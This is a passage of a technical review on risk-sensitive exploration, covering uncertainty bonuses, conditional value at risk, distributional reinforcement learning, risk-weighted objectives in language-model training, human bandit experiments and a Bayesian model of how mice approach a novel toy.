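score = average return + a × epistemic spread − b × aleatoric spread

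where each spread is the square root of the corresponding variance, and a and b are weights that the designer chooses. If both weights are 0.5, the familiar machine scores 5, the noisy machine 3.5 and the new machine 6.5. The agent sensibly tries the new machine.

The epistemic bonus rewards the agent for learning, while the aleatoric penalty makes it averse to risk. A risk-neutral agent doesn't need the penalty and only has to avoid mistaking noise for something it can learn. Other ways of avoiding risk don't require separating the two kinds of uncertainty. For example, conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes, can respond to both.

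The rule fails badly in the corridor. The agent doesn't know whether the corridor is a trap, so all the uncertainty is epistemic and adds to the score. The table shows the result for q = 0.3 and a = 1. Staying in the room is worth 10.

| Value of the trap | Average return from going in | Epistemic spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| −100 | −16 | 55 | 39 |
| −1,000 | −286 | 467 | 181 |

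A worse trap makes the corridor more attractive, because the models then disagree more about the return. Halving the weight keeps the agent out when the trap is worth −1,000, but the agent still enters when the trap is worth −100. A bonus for disagreement about the next observation, instead of the return, would stay the same however harmful the trap was.

Turning the bonus into a penalty, as offline methods do, creates the opposite problem. Subtracting half the spread keeps the agent out of the corridor in all three cases. But it also lowers the new slot machine's score from 5 to 3.5, so the agent never tries it, even though one play would do little harm and resolve the uncertainty.

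The agent should therefore approach some unknown things and avoid others, even when its epistemic uncertainty about them is the same. The choice depends on whether the agent would survive and could still use what it learned, which the variance doesn't measure. An ideal Bayesian planner accounts for this by simulating what would happen afterwards. An agent that relies on a simple score needs another estimate, such as the probability of a catastrophe, to decide whether uncertainty should count for or against an option.

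Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, describe the same conflict in people. The unknown is worth learning about but may be dangerous, and in a stable environment the same kind of uncertainty drives people both to explore it and to avoid it. To separate these motives, the study used six slot machines whose payouts sometimes flipped without warning from mostly gains to mostly losses. Players could be unsure what a machine paid, and could also suspect that its payouts had just changed.

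The 62 players' choices best matched a model that avoided machines with poorly known payouts and sought machines that had probably changed. This model fitted 82 per cent of the players better than one that only sought change. In simulations, it also earned more than models with only one of these tendencies, and avoiding poorly known machines earned more than seeking them. The advantage of avoiding them may depend on the frequent flips, which quickly make knowledge out of date. The players could lose only a couple of francs at a time, so the experiment doesn't test how they would treat a mistake they couldn't undo.

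### New objects and uncertain payoffs

New options usually have uncertain payoffs, so it is hard to tell whether people are responding to the novelty or the uncertainty. Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Uncertainty Interact to Regulate the Balance Between Exploration and Exploitation*, separated the two with 20 imaginary casinos. Each casino had two slot machines that players had never seen and three familiar ones. Every machine's chance of paying out was reset in each new casino, so even a familiar machine could have an unknown payoff.

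When two machines had about the same expected payoff, the 32 players tended to choose a new machine over a familiar one. Between two familiar machines, they tended to avoid the one with the more uncertain payoff. A second experiment with 79 people gave the same results. The uncertainty they avoided was epistemic, since it shrank as they tried a machine, and artificial agents are usually designed to seek it.

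Both tendencies grew stronger towards the end of each visit to a casino. Avoiding uncertain payoffs makes sense when few plays are left, because there is less chance to use what one learns. But by the same reasoning, new machines should have become less attractive, and they became more attractive. Cockburn and colleagues explain this with a model in which new machines start with high estimated values and novelty also weakens the effect of uncertainty. They couldn't tell from the players' choices alone whether novelty raised the starting values or added a separate bonus, but brain scans supported high starting values.

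In *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) adapted the task for 122 people aged 8 to 27, who searched hiding places for coins. The table shows how often they chose the newer or the more uncertain place when the expected payoffs were nearly equal.

| Age group | Chose the newer place (%) | Chose the more uncertain place (%) |
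|---|---|---|
| Children | 59.1 | 52.7 |
| Adolescents | 59.1 | 48.9 |
| Adults | 58.3 | 41.9 |

Attraction to novelty hardly changed with age, but aversion to uncertain payoffs grew. Children took longer when they chose an uncertain place, so they seem to have noticed the uncertainty without avoiding it. The worst possible outcome was finding no coin, so fear of serious harm probably doesn't explain the adults' choices.

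Group averages can also hide large differences between people. In *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues found that some of their 56 participants consistently sought uncertainty and others consistently avoided it. These preferences were stable from day to day and could cancel out in the average.

### People in a random environment

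People may also be susceptible to something like the noisy-television problem. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 57 people moved through a network of images by clicking on one of three disks. One click led to a set of 50 images where most moves went to another image at random. Another route led to a prize. Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew that there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but were not told that each person could in practice reach only one of them.

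People who had found the 2-franc prize kept searching, which was reasonable because they knew better prizes existed. But they spent a lot of that time among the random images, and their searches didn't get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some people who had found the 4-franc prize also went back to the random images, although they had nothing to gain. Poor memory doesn't seem to be the reason, because at the end 30 of the 57 participants drew the whole route towards the prize correctly, and each individual link was drawn by at least three-quarters of them.

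Modirshanechi and colleagues compared models in which people seek novelty, meaning images they have rarely seen, with models in which people seek surprise or information gain. An agent that seeks information gain eventually stops seeking out the random images. The novelty model fitted best, predicting over 60 per cent of individual choices in the last round, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. But it has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers describe it as a summary of the data that may not reflect how people decide.

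They also point out that clicking through the random images is more like changing channels or scrolling through social media than watching static. Each click showed participants a picture they might not have seen for a while, and they gave up only time to see it.

The model without a novelty reward started with high value estimates, as in Cockburn and colleagues' explanation, but fitted worse here. *Novelty is not surprise* reports the same result for an earlier task with several steps. The results may differ because the casino players chose between two machines they could see, while these participants had to find their way back to images they had rarely visited. High starting values fade with experience, so they give less reason to return.

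## What changes when an agent gives extra weight to its worst outcomes?

An agent that penalises uncertainty avoids unexpectedly good outcomes as well as disasters. A designer who worries only about disasters can instead have the agent give extra weight to its lowest possible returns. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible return.

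In the corridor example, an agent with α = 0.1 looks only at the worst tenth of outcomes. If the probability q of a trap is 0.1 or more, that whole tenth consists of traps and the corridor is worth 0. If q is smaller, the worst tenth includes some good corridors too, and

CVaR = 20 (1 − q/α)

This exceeds the 10 from staying in the room only when q is below α/2, so reducing α from 1 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05.

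The formula can also be read as an ordinary average taken after an imaginary adversary is allowed to multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. With α = 0.1, the adversary can raise q from 0.04 to 0.4, which makes the corridor worth 12.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent had the same threshold of 0.05, but it entered the corridor at q = 0.04 even if the trap was worth −1,000. The CVaR agent values that corridor at −388 and stays out. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) distinguishes robust methods, which guard against the worst plausible case regardless of its probability, from risk-sensitive methods, which take that probability into account.

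CVaR can't correct for a bad prior, and neither can a penalty for traps. At q = 0.01, the agent values the corridor at 18 and enters it, even if most such corridors are traps.

### Learning the spread of returns

To calculate a CVaR, the agent needs the full distribution of returns, which *distributional reinforcement learning* estimates. One version, C51, fixes 51 possible returns and learns a probability for each. Another fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, called *quantiles*. If it learns ten quantiles, each represents a tenth of the outcomes.

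The agent learns a quantile by moving its estimate up or down in unequal steps. For the 5th percentile, it moves the estimate up by 0.05 of a step when the return is higher and down by 0.95 of a step when the return is lower. These moves balance when one return in twenty falls below the estimate. Here too, the agent can bootstrap from the reward plus the discounted quantiles of the next state.

Suppose the corridor floor gives way at random under 30 per cent of visitors, and the agent has practised there many times in a simulator with resets. Its ten quantiles are three 0s and seven 20s, which average 14. The lowest five average 8, which is the CVaR at α = 0.5. If the agent had not practised there, a low quantile would not be evidence of danger.

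### Three ways to be cautious over time

An agent that makes a single choice can pick the option with the highest CVaR. If it has to choose again, it also needs a rule for applying α at later steps. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows that three reasonable rules can lead to different actions.

In their example, an agent with α = 0.1 starts at A. It can accept a sure loss of 4 or go right, which gives 2 nine times in ten and otherwise leads to B. At B, it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that gives 1 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise. Evaluated from A, going right and taking the sure 0 at B has a CVaR of 0, while going right and gambling at B has a CVaR of 0.7. The best plan is therefore to go right and gamble if the agent reaches B.

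- **Fixed CVaR** uses α = 0.1 again at B. The gamble now scores −2, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the 0.
- **Precommitted CVaR** keeps to the judgement made at A. The one-in-ten chance of reaching B was the whole of the worst tenth, so α rises to 1 there. The agent compares averages and gambles.
- **Nested CVaR** works backwards, taking the worst tenth at B and then the worst tenth of the results at A. It never makes a plan it will later reject, but its caution multiplies.

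Gagne and Dayan give a more extreme example, in which a series of unlikely accidents after B ends in a loss of 5. The chance of that loss from A is one in 10,000. But each accident falls in the worst tenth of outcomes at its own step, so the nested agent values going right at −5 and accepts the sure loss of 4 instead.

They also compare the rules in a small grid with lava below it. Leaving on the right gives a reward of 3, leaving on the left gives −2, and falling in gives −15. Every move risks a slip towards the lava, and the risk is twice as high for moves to the right. At α = 0.18, the nested agent leaves on the left at once. The fixed agent heads right but turns back if it slips. The precommitted agent can lose its caution near the lava. It keeps heading right even along the edge, where an agent that started there with the same α would turn back.

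Many CVaR methods nevertheless aim at the precommitted version, which is hard to calculate because the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far, as *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a step-by-step calculation that tracks only the current state and the current α. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample in which this method calculates a CVaR of 100 but picks actions whose true CVaR is 0.

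Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace such errors to inconsistent values of α at later steps. They also prove that in some environments no single policy of this kind is best for every starting α, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution.

### Risk aversion that looks like stubbornness

Gagne and Dayan also looked for CVaR in human choices by reanalysing data from 792 people who had played a 200-round game. In each round, a player chose one of two symbols, which led by chance to one of two pairs of coloured squares, and then chose a square from that pair, which might pay out. The squares' chances of paying out drifted over time, so players became less sure about any square they hadn't tried recently.

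For 40.2 per cent of the players, a model that chose by CVaR fitted better than one that chose by the average, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Many of these players had an α below 0.2. Under the earlier type of model, such people had looked like slow learners who tended to repeat their choices. In a simulation where a familiar option stopped giving rewards, a risk-neutral player switched to the alternative on trial 10, while increasingly risk-averse players switched on trial 11, 12 or 13. The risk-averse players had learned just as fast but were less sure about the alternative.

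The average improvement in fit across all players was small, and the game was too simple to distinguish which of the three rules people follow. The stakes were also very low, so the result is weak evidence of how people treat serious danger.

### Why cautious agents learn less

An agent that sticks with a familiar option also can't find out that another one is safe. If an agent can walk out of a bad corridor and lose only one step, an ideal risk-neutral planner goes in whenever q is below 0.91. With α = 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.091, so the agent refuses a corridor that is 90 per cent likely to be good.

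An agent that gives extra weight to its worst outcomes may even refuse to gather information. At q = 0.3, the risk-neutral planner spent a step looking through the window, which was worth 15.3 on average. But in the worst tenth of cases, the agent sees a bad corridor and has wasted a step, so it gets 9 instead of 10. The agent with α = 0.1 ignores the cases in which looking would lead to a better choice, so it stays where it is and learns nothing.

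In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually had a low safety cost, but a guard occasionally made it very high. The long route had a fixed cost within the allowed limit. A risk-averse agent should have taken the long route, but when the guard appeared rarely enough, the agent took neither. The researchers think the agent had explored too little and overestimated the long route's cost.

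Caution can also waste the experience an agent collects. A simple way to train for CVaR is to learn only from the worst fraction of attempts, so at α = 0.2 the agent ignores four attempts out of five. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also trains the agent to raise the return at the edge of the worst fifth. It tests this method on a simulated lunar lander, where landing on the right adds a random amount to the return that averages zero but is often large and negative. Of the methods compared, only this one learned to land on the left almost every time.

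### Optimism about the worst outcomes

An agent can aim for a cautious policy and still explore optimistically. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) have the agent overestimate the CVaR of unfamiliar actions. It moves a share c/√n of the probability from the lowest returns to the highest possible return, where n is the number of times it has tried the action and c sets the strength of the optimism.

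Suppose an action has returned 0 one time in five and 10 otherwise, and the highest possible return is 20. At α = 0.25, its CVaR is 2. If c is 0.4 and the agent has tried the action four times, it moves a fifth of the probability from the lowest returns to 20. That removes all the zeros and raises the CVaR to 10. After 100 tries it moves only 4 per cent, and the CVaR is 3.6. The agent therefore tries the action early on, but the zeros lower its estimate more as the number of tries grows.

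Keramati and colleagues tested the method at α = 0.25 on three simulated problems: deciding when to replace a machine, choosing HIV drugs and setting insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. Their agent learned good cautious policies faster than agents that explored at random. For diabetes, the researchers chose the settings on one simulated patient and tested them on three others. The table shows how many training episodes included dangerously high or low blood sugar.

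| Patient | Random exploration (%) | Optimism about CVaR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| Adult 4 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Adult 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The optimistic agent did less harm because it learned safe dosing sooner. That benefit depends on patients surviving its early mistakes, and Keramati and colleagues recommend the method only where outcomes may be undesirable but not catastrophic. The agent gives the highest possible value to any action it has never tried, so it would enter the corridor at any q, as R-MAX does.

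McCarthy and colleagues' agent, ORAC, is optimistic only when gathering data. It has one policy for exploring and another for use after training. An ensemble of networks estimates the quantiles of the safety cost. The exploring policy uses a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of the cost's CVaR, and gives cost more weight whenever cost exceeds the limit. ORAC learned to take the long route through the maze. It also balanced reward and cost better than earlier methods in simulated robot navigation and building energy management. But it would still enter an unknown trap if its estimate of the trap's cost were low.

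### Exploring with the best returns, driving by the worst

The upper quantiles can serve as an exploration bonus. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a bonus for the full spread of returns causes the noisy-television problem. Given ten slot machines, the best of which paid out much more steadily than the others, the agent kept playing the noisy ones. Mavrin and colleagues therefore multiply the bonus by a factor that shrinks roughly as √(log t / t), where t is the number of steps so far. They also measure the spread only above the median, so that a chance of an unusually low return doesn't attract the agent.

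On 49 Atari games, this raised total reward during training by an average of 483 per cent over the same algorithm with random exploration. A few games with huge gains can dominate the average, but the method also did better on 12 of 14 hard games. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later found that more accurate estimates of the spread made the same bonus more effective.

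Mavrin and colleagues then trained a simulated car in this way and tested it with two decision rules. One picked the action with the highest average return, and the other picked the action with the highest 10th-percentile return. The car drove about 100 kilometres under each rule.

| Average distance between incidents (km) | Best average | Best 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in the opposite lane | 1.35 | 4.55 |
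| Hitting a fixed object | 3.54 | No incidents |
| Hitting another car | 1.53 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 16.41 | 52.33 |

The cautious rule made most incidents rarer without any further training, but it also made the car hit other cars twice as often, though with about half the impact. The comparison for pedestrians rests on only about six collisions against two. Extra weight on the worst returns helps only if the rewards show which outcomes are worst. During training, every kind of incident had carried the same penalty of 1, so the agent couldn't learn from its returns that hitting a person is worse than driving on a pavement.

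### Planning against an adversary

Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to Bayes-adaptive planning by treating planning as a game against the imaginary adversary. The adversary can make bad environments more likely, bad luck within an environment more likely, or both, as long as it doesn't multiply the probability of any sequence of events by more than 1/α. At α = 0.1 the limit is 10, so it could double the probability of a bad environment and multiply that of a run of bad luck there by five. The agent is therefore averse both to not knowing its environment and to chance, and the designer doesn't have to set a separate weight for each.

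A tree search alternates between the agent's actions, the adversary's changes to the probabilities, and random outcomes. Because the adversary can choose from infinitely many changes, a second algorithm suggests promising ones to try.

In one test, the agent started with 10 units of money and could bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It estimated that it would win 10 rounds in 11 on average, but the true odds were unknown. In the other test, the agent had to drive a car across a town where the traffic on each type of road was unknown, and it scored 80 minus its travel time. The table shows results over 2,000 episodes.

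| Task | Planner | Worst 3% | Worst 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | Risk-neutral | 0 | 17.1 | 59.4 |
| Betting | α = 0.2 | 0 | 20.1 | 46.8 |
| Betting | α = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Driving | Risk-neutral | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| Driving | α = 0.2 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Driving | α = 0.03 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

Each planner behaved as its designers intended, but its caution had serious drawbacks. At α = 0.03, the betting agent almost never risked its money, so it gave up most of the possible winnings and never learned how good the odds were.

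The betting game also shows why a planner needs to account separately for its uncertainty about the odds. Another cautious planner treated 10/11 as the known chance of winning each round. Under that assumption, six straight losses happen about once in 1.8 million games. Under the actual prior, a player who loses once is probably in a bad environment and will lose again, so six straight losses happen in about 1.9 per cent of games. At α = 0.03, that planner lost everything in its worst 3 per cent of games.

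Rigter and colleagues' method needs simple priors. It also extends the 2015 calculation that later turned out to have counterexamples, so its theory is less secure than it first seemed. The scores in the table don't depend on that theory, because they come from returns the agents received.

### Seeking risk in language-model training

The same mathematics can make an agent bolder. A common *risk-seeking* objective is

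(1/β) log E[ e^(βr) ]

where r is the return and E is the average. A β near zero gives the ordinary average, a large positive β approaches the best outcome and a large negative β approaches the worst. In the corridor, a β of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.73, and −0.1 lowers it to 0.27.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) describes risk-seeking as a form of optimism. But a risk-seeking agent still prefers a noisy slot machine after it has learned the odds, while an optimistic agent no longer does. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its method rewards an agent for the best of several sampled actions, with the aim of making it explore what it doesn't know rather than seek risk.

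In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the risk-seeking objective to stop language models from settling on a few ways of solving problems. They first tried it on 100 slot machines with fixed payouts, where the player started out strongly favouring a machine that paid 0.6. With ordinary training, the player stayed with that machine, but with a β of 4 or more, it found the machine that paid 1.

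For mathematics problems, the objective makes the model learn more from rare correct answers and less from common ones. If the model solves a problem once in 16 attempts, the correct answer gets a training weight of 2.14 with β = 2, compared with 0.94 in the ordinary method. If it solves the problem 15 times in 16, each correct answer gets about 0.03 instead of 0.06.

On six mathematics tests, this raised the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved within 32 attempts from 45.3 to 48.3 per cent, and the share it solved in one attempt from 26.6 to 28.6 per cent. But the model became less reliable on a few problems it had always solved. With hundreds of attempts per problem, two of the five models still did worse than before any training.

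Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *RiskPO*. They grouped questions into bundles of five, gave extra weight to the lowest-scoring fifth of bundles and ignored the highest-scoring fifth. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.65 per cent on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.41 per cent for the ordinary method. When they favoured high-scoring bundles instead, the model's answers quickly became less varied and its progress stalled.

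The two results are compatible because the methods measure risk over different groups. When the group is many answers to one hard question, the rare high score marks a correct answer, so seeking risk gives that answer more weight. When the group is a bundle of questions, avoiding risk gives more weight to the hard ones, because they produce the low scores. Both methods therefore focus training on what the model can't yet do. *CurveRL* (2026) concludes that no such objective is best independent of a particular design goal.

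In this kind of training, "risk-averse" has little to do with danger. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a use closer to the term's original one. Training maximises the average score of the worst fraction of a model's responses to each prompt, so that the model gives fewer very bad responses.

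## Do mice meeting a new object behave like cautious learners?

Pessimistic beliefs and risk aversion can produce the same caution. Shen et al. tried to estimate both from each mouse's behaviour, using a Bayes-adaptive model that maximises a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR).

### Twenty-six mice and a toy

The mice came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues, 2022). Each mouse explored an empty arena 60 centimetres square for 25 minutes a day on two days. The researchers then taped a toy to the floor near one corner and gave the mouse at least four more daily sessions. The toy was harmless and brought no reward. Of the 26 mice, 17 had undergone sham brain surgery as controls for another part of the study.

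Software tracked each mouse's nose and tail whenever either came within 7 centimetres of the toy. In a *tail-behind* approach, the nose stays closer to the toy than the tail does throughout, which Akiti and colleagues interpret as cautious inspection. In a *tail-exposed* approach, the tail is closer than the nose at some point.

In the first ten minutes, every mouse approached with its tail behind. After that the mice diverged, and the differences lasted. The time a mouse spent near the toy on the first day correlated with its time there on the second day (0.87) and the fourth (0.66). It was not reliably related to the time the mouse had spent in the same corner when the corner was empty, so the mice differed in how they responded to the toy, not just in how much they liked the corner.

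Shen et al. sorted the mice into three groups.

| Group | Mice | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Switched to tail-exposed approaches, spent a lot of time near the toy, then less |
| Intermediate | 5 | Switched to tail-exposed approaches and kept spending about as much time near the toy |
| Timid | 9 | Never switched, and visited less over time but did not stop |

### A hazard that rises during each visit

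In the model, a simulated mouse chooses between staying in a safe "nest", which stands for everywhere away from the toy, and making a cautious or confident visit. A visit lasts two to four turns. The mouse imagines that a predator could detect it at the toy, and that it would then have to escape or die. A cautious visit reveals less about the toy but makes escape more likely.

The *hazard* h(t) is the probability of detection once the mouse has spent t turns at the toy:

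h(t) = h(t − 1) + [1 − h(t − 1)] θ(t)

The hazard is zero on the first turn, and θ(t) sets how much turn t adds to it. Going back to the nest resets the hazard, as if the predator had lost track of the mouse. In the model, this is why mice keep retreating from a toy that has never harmed them.

The mouse has a prior for each θ and lowers its estimate after every safe visit. The more firmly it holds the prior, the more slowly the estimate falls. Suppose two mice both start with an estimate of 25 per cent for the second turn. The first mouse's prior is equivalent to 4 past visits, 1 of which ended in detection, and the second's to 40 visits, 10 of which did. After 10 safe visits, the first mouse estimates the hazard at 1 in 14, or 7 per cent, and the second at 10 in 50, or 20 per cent.

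Safe short visits also make longer ones look safer. If both mice think the third turn adds 25 per cent of the remaining probability, h(3) starts at 44 per cent. After the ten safe two-turn visits, it falls to 30 per cent for the first mouse and 40 per cent for the second, so the first has more reason to lengthen its visits. But neither estimate can fall below 25 per cent until the mouse stays for a third turn, because shorter visits give no evidence about what that turn adds.

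### A supply of curiosity

The mouse visits the toy at all because of an exploration bonus, which it draws from a pool G. Each turn at the toy gives the mouse a share ω of the pool and removes the same amount. The pool also refills by f per turn, up to its starting size G₀:

G(t + 1) = min{ (1 − ω) G(t) + f, G₀ }

Refilling the pool represents forgetting, or a belief that the toy may have changed. On a confident visit, ω is 1.1/G₀, and on a cautious one it is 11 per cent smaller. A full pool of any size therefore gives a bonus of 1.1 on the first turn of a confident visit and 0.98 on the first turn of a cautious one, but a larger pool lasts longer. Because confident visits supply the bonus faster, the mouse has a reason to switch to them once the hazard looks low enough.

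The last part of the model is nested CVaR. The worst outcomes are detection and death, so a lower α makes visits shorter and more cautious.

The model has nine adjustable parameters for each mouse: six for the hazard prior, plus α, the pool's starting size and its refill rate. Shen et al. simulated many mice with different parameter values and kept the values that came closest to reproducing the real mouse's behaviour. But they summarised each real mouse's behaviour with only four or five numbers, such as when it changed its style of approach and how long its visits lasted. With more parameters than measurements, a close fit is weak evidence that the model is right. The model also fails to reproduce some behaviour. For example, its simulated visits can only get longer, while a few real mice made shorter visits later on.

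### How timid mice censor their own evidence

The best-fitting settings for timid mice were a low α and hazard priors that rose steeply with time at the toy and were slow to change. For brave mice, they were flexible priors with a lower hazard for long visits.

Timidity lasts in the model because curiosity runs out before the mouse has disproved its fear. Suppose the two mice from the hazard example make cautious two-turn visits, start with a bonus pool of 10 that doesn't refill, and consider only the next visit. Detection carries an average penalty of 5. The first visit has a bonus of 1.86 and an expected penalty of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, so both mice go. By the fourth visit, the bonus is down to 1.00. The mouse with the firmly held prior still puts the hazard at 23 per cent, which makes the expected penalty 1.16, so it stays in the nest. The other mouse makes seven visits before it stops, and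 by then it puts the hazard at 9 per cent.

If the pool refills, the mouse with the firm prior goes back when the bonus for a visit exceeds 1.16, while the other mouse needs only about 0.45. This would explain why the timid mice kept making occasional visits. Each visit was too short to teach them much.

Shen et al. call this *self-censoring*. It resembles the fox that stops digging after the bad luck of meeting too many badgers, except that the mouse's visits have all been safe. The model predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually become confident, and that forcing them to stay near the toy would speed this up. The sessions ended too early to test the first prediction.

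A mouse may also stay away from the toy because it isn't interested. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (2026) argues that neophobia depends on both fear and motivation, so an animal that eats a new food may want it enough to overcome its fear.

### Pessimistic beliefs or aversion to risk?

Fitting the model could not show whether timid mice had pessimistic beliefs or a stronger aversion to bad outcomes. A mouse that puts the hazard at 12.5 per cent but has an α of 0.5 can double the probability of the worst outcome, so it acts like a risk-neutral mouse that puts the hazard at 25 per cent. In all the groups, Shen et al. could fit a mouse's behaviour about equally well with more risk aversion and a milder prior, or with less risk aversion and a harsher one.

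Shen et al. tested the method by simulating mice with known settings and trying to recover those settings from the simulated behaviour. They report in an appendix that the average estimates were close to the true values for the bonus pool and refill rate but poor for α and most of the hazard prior. The method can therefore measure a mouse's curiosity much better than it can identify the source of its caution.

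When Shen et al. made every simulated mouse risk-neutral and varied only the priors, curiosity and refill rate, the model fitted the full range of behaviour just as well. It fitted less well when they gave all the mice the same hazard prior and varied α instead. Some mice, for example, moved from cautious two-turn visits to confident three-turn visits and never stayed for four. Lowering α in a simulated mouse that would otherwise reach four turns delays its switch to confident visits, and eventually prevents it, but never makes it stop at three. It stops at three only if it believes that the fourth turn is especially dangerous.

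A model can therefore describe these mice without built-in risk aversion, as long as each mouse can have its own prior beliefs about danger. The mice may still have such an aversion. The comparison also favours priors because they have six adjustable numbers per mouse, while α is only one. The paper describes both results without showing the data.

In principle, experience should separate the two explanations, because it corrects a belief but leaves an attitude to risk unchanged. If the true hazard were 5 per cent, an experienced risk-neutral mouse would treat it as 5 per cent, while one with an α of 0.5 would still treat it as 10 per cent. But the true hazard in this arena was zero, so with experience both mice would treat it as zero. Shen et al. told reviewers that they had expected the experiment to separate the two explanations, but now think this would take a series of environments,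 partly because it is hard to convince an animal that any one place will never change.

The fitted priors may be inborn or learned. All 26 mice were cautious before they had any experience with the toy, which is consistent with an inborn prior, but they could also have generalised from earlier experiences. The differences between the mice are less likely to be genetic, since one reviewer notes that laboratory mice like these may differ very little genetically.

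### A familiar toy in an unexpected place

Akiti and colleagues also gave nine mice the toy in their home cages for half an hour a day over four to seven days before putting it in the arena. These mice spent more time near the toy than mice that had never seen it, the opposite of what a simple novelty bonus predicts. They too began with tail-behind approaches but switched quickly. A familiar object in an unexpected place therefore seems enough to cause brief caution, while a new object prolongs it.

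Shen et al. classed eight of the nine as brave and one as intermediate. The nine had lower and more certain estimates of the hazard, and smaller bonus pools, than 11 brave mice that met a new toy. In the model, getting to know the toy had reduced both fear and curiosity.

The nine mice also had a higher α, meaning less risk aversion. If α measures a lasting temperament, a few hours with a toy shouldn't change it. The difference probably arises because the fitting method confounds α with the prior, so its α values for individual mice are not a reliable measure of their attitude to risk.

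### A rival account without planning

Akiti and colleagues explain the same behaviour with a *model-free* learner, which learns predictions directly from experience and doesn't plan. The mouse learns to predict threat in the way a standard agent learns to predict reward:

1. The toy starts out with a threat value that depends on how strongly it stimulates the senses.
2. With each approach, the mouse learns to expect this threat a little earlier, so its threat prediction just before it reaches the toy goes up.
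3. Nothing bad happens at the toy, so the toy's own threat value gradually falls to zero, and the earlier prediction eventually follows.
4. Before reaching the toy, the mouse compares its prediction, with a margin of error, to a fixed threshold. It engages with the toy if the whole range is below the threshold, avoids the toy if the whole range is above, and otherwise approaches cautiously.

A mouse with a low starting value is cautious only until its margin of error shrinks. If the starting value is high, the prediction passes the threshold before harmless experience can lower it, and the mouse then avoids the toy and stops learning about it.

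Both models include self-censoring, but they differ in how fear changes. In Akiti and colleagues' model, a mouse can become more afraid over several harmless encounters. In the Bayesian model, the estimated hazard only falls, and visits become rarer because curiosity falls faster. The decision rule in Akiti and colleagues' model also has a separate term for danger, with its own prediction and threshold. A risk-neutral Bayesian mouse instead weighs the harm of dying against the bonus in a single return.

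The rival account has more direct support from brain studies. Akiti and colleagues propose that dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, signals errors in threat prediction. They destroyed the dopamine cells that supply this area in 17 mice, which then spent more time near a new toy and made more tail-exposed approaches than 17 control mice. Among 15 other mice, those with a stronger dopamine response on the first day tended to spend less time near the toy and take longer to expose their tails. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (2025) links hungry mice's greater exploration of new objects to weaker dopamine signals in the same area.

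The Bayesian model covers more of the behaviour, including how long visits last and the timid mice's later returns. The two accounts could be compatible. Shen et al. suggest that dopamine in the tail of the striatum might set the hazard prior or how bad the mouse imagines an attack would be. They add that a mouse could behave like a planner by following habits that evolution or earlier planning had shaped.

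### Two terms in the model, perhaps one in the brain

A reviewer of the first version, Shen and Dayan's *Risking your Tail*, objected that many explanations could fit such a simple task and that the model was "at this time only a hypothesis". Shen et al. replied that they knew of no other model of risk-sensitive exploration to compare it with, and that removing any part except CVaR made some mice hard to fit. They accepted that the experiment can't show whether mice calculate probabilities while they explore. They also softened their claims about the mice's attitudes to risk and dropped a comparison with anxiety and depression from the abstract.

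The reviewer also questioned whether the mice knew the arena was safe. Shen et al. answered that the mice avoided the centre more once the toy was there, which suggests they were responding to the toy and not to the arena.

The model's designers made the hazard and the bonus separate, and every version they fitted had both, so a good fit can't show that the brain keeps danger and curiosity separate. Akiti and colleagues describe an alternative that uses only the mouse's prediction of how surprising the toy will be. The mouse investigates cautiously when this prediction is moderate, avoids the toy when it is high and relaxes when it is low. This is close to a Wundt curve, and it also reproduces a range of behaviour from engagement to avoidance.

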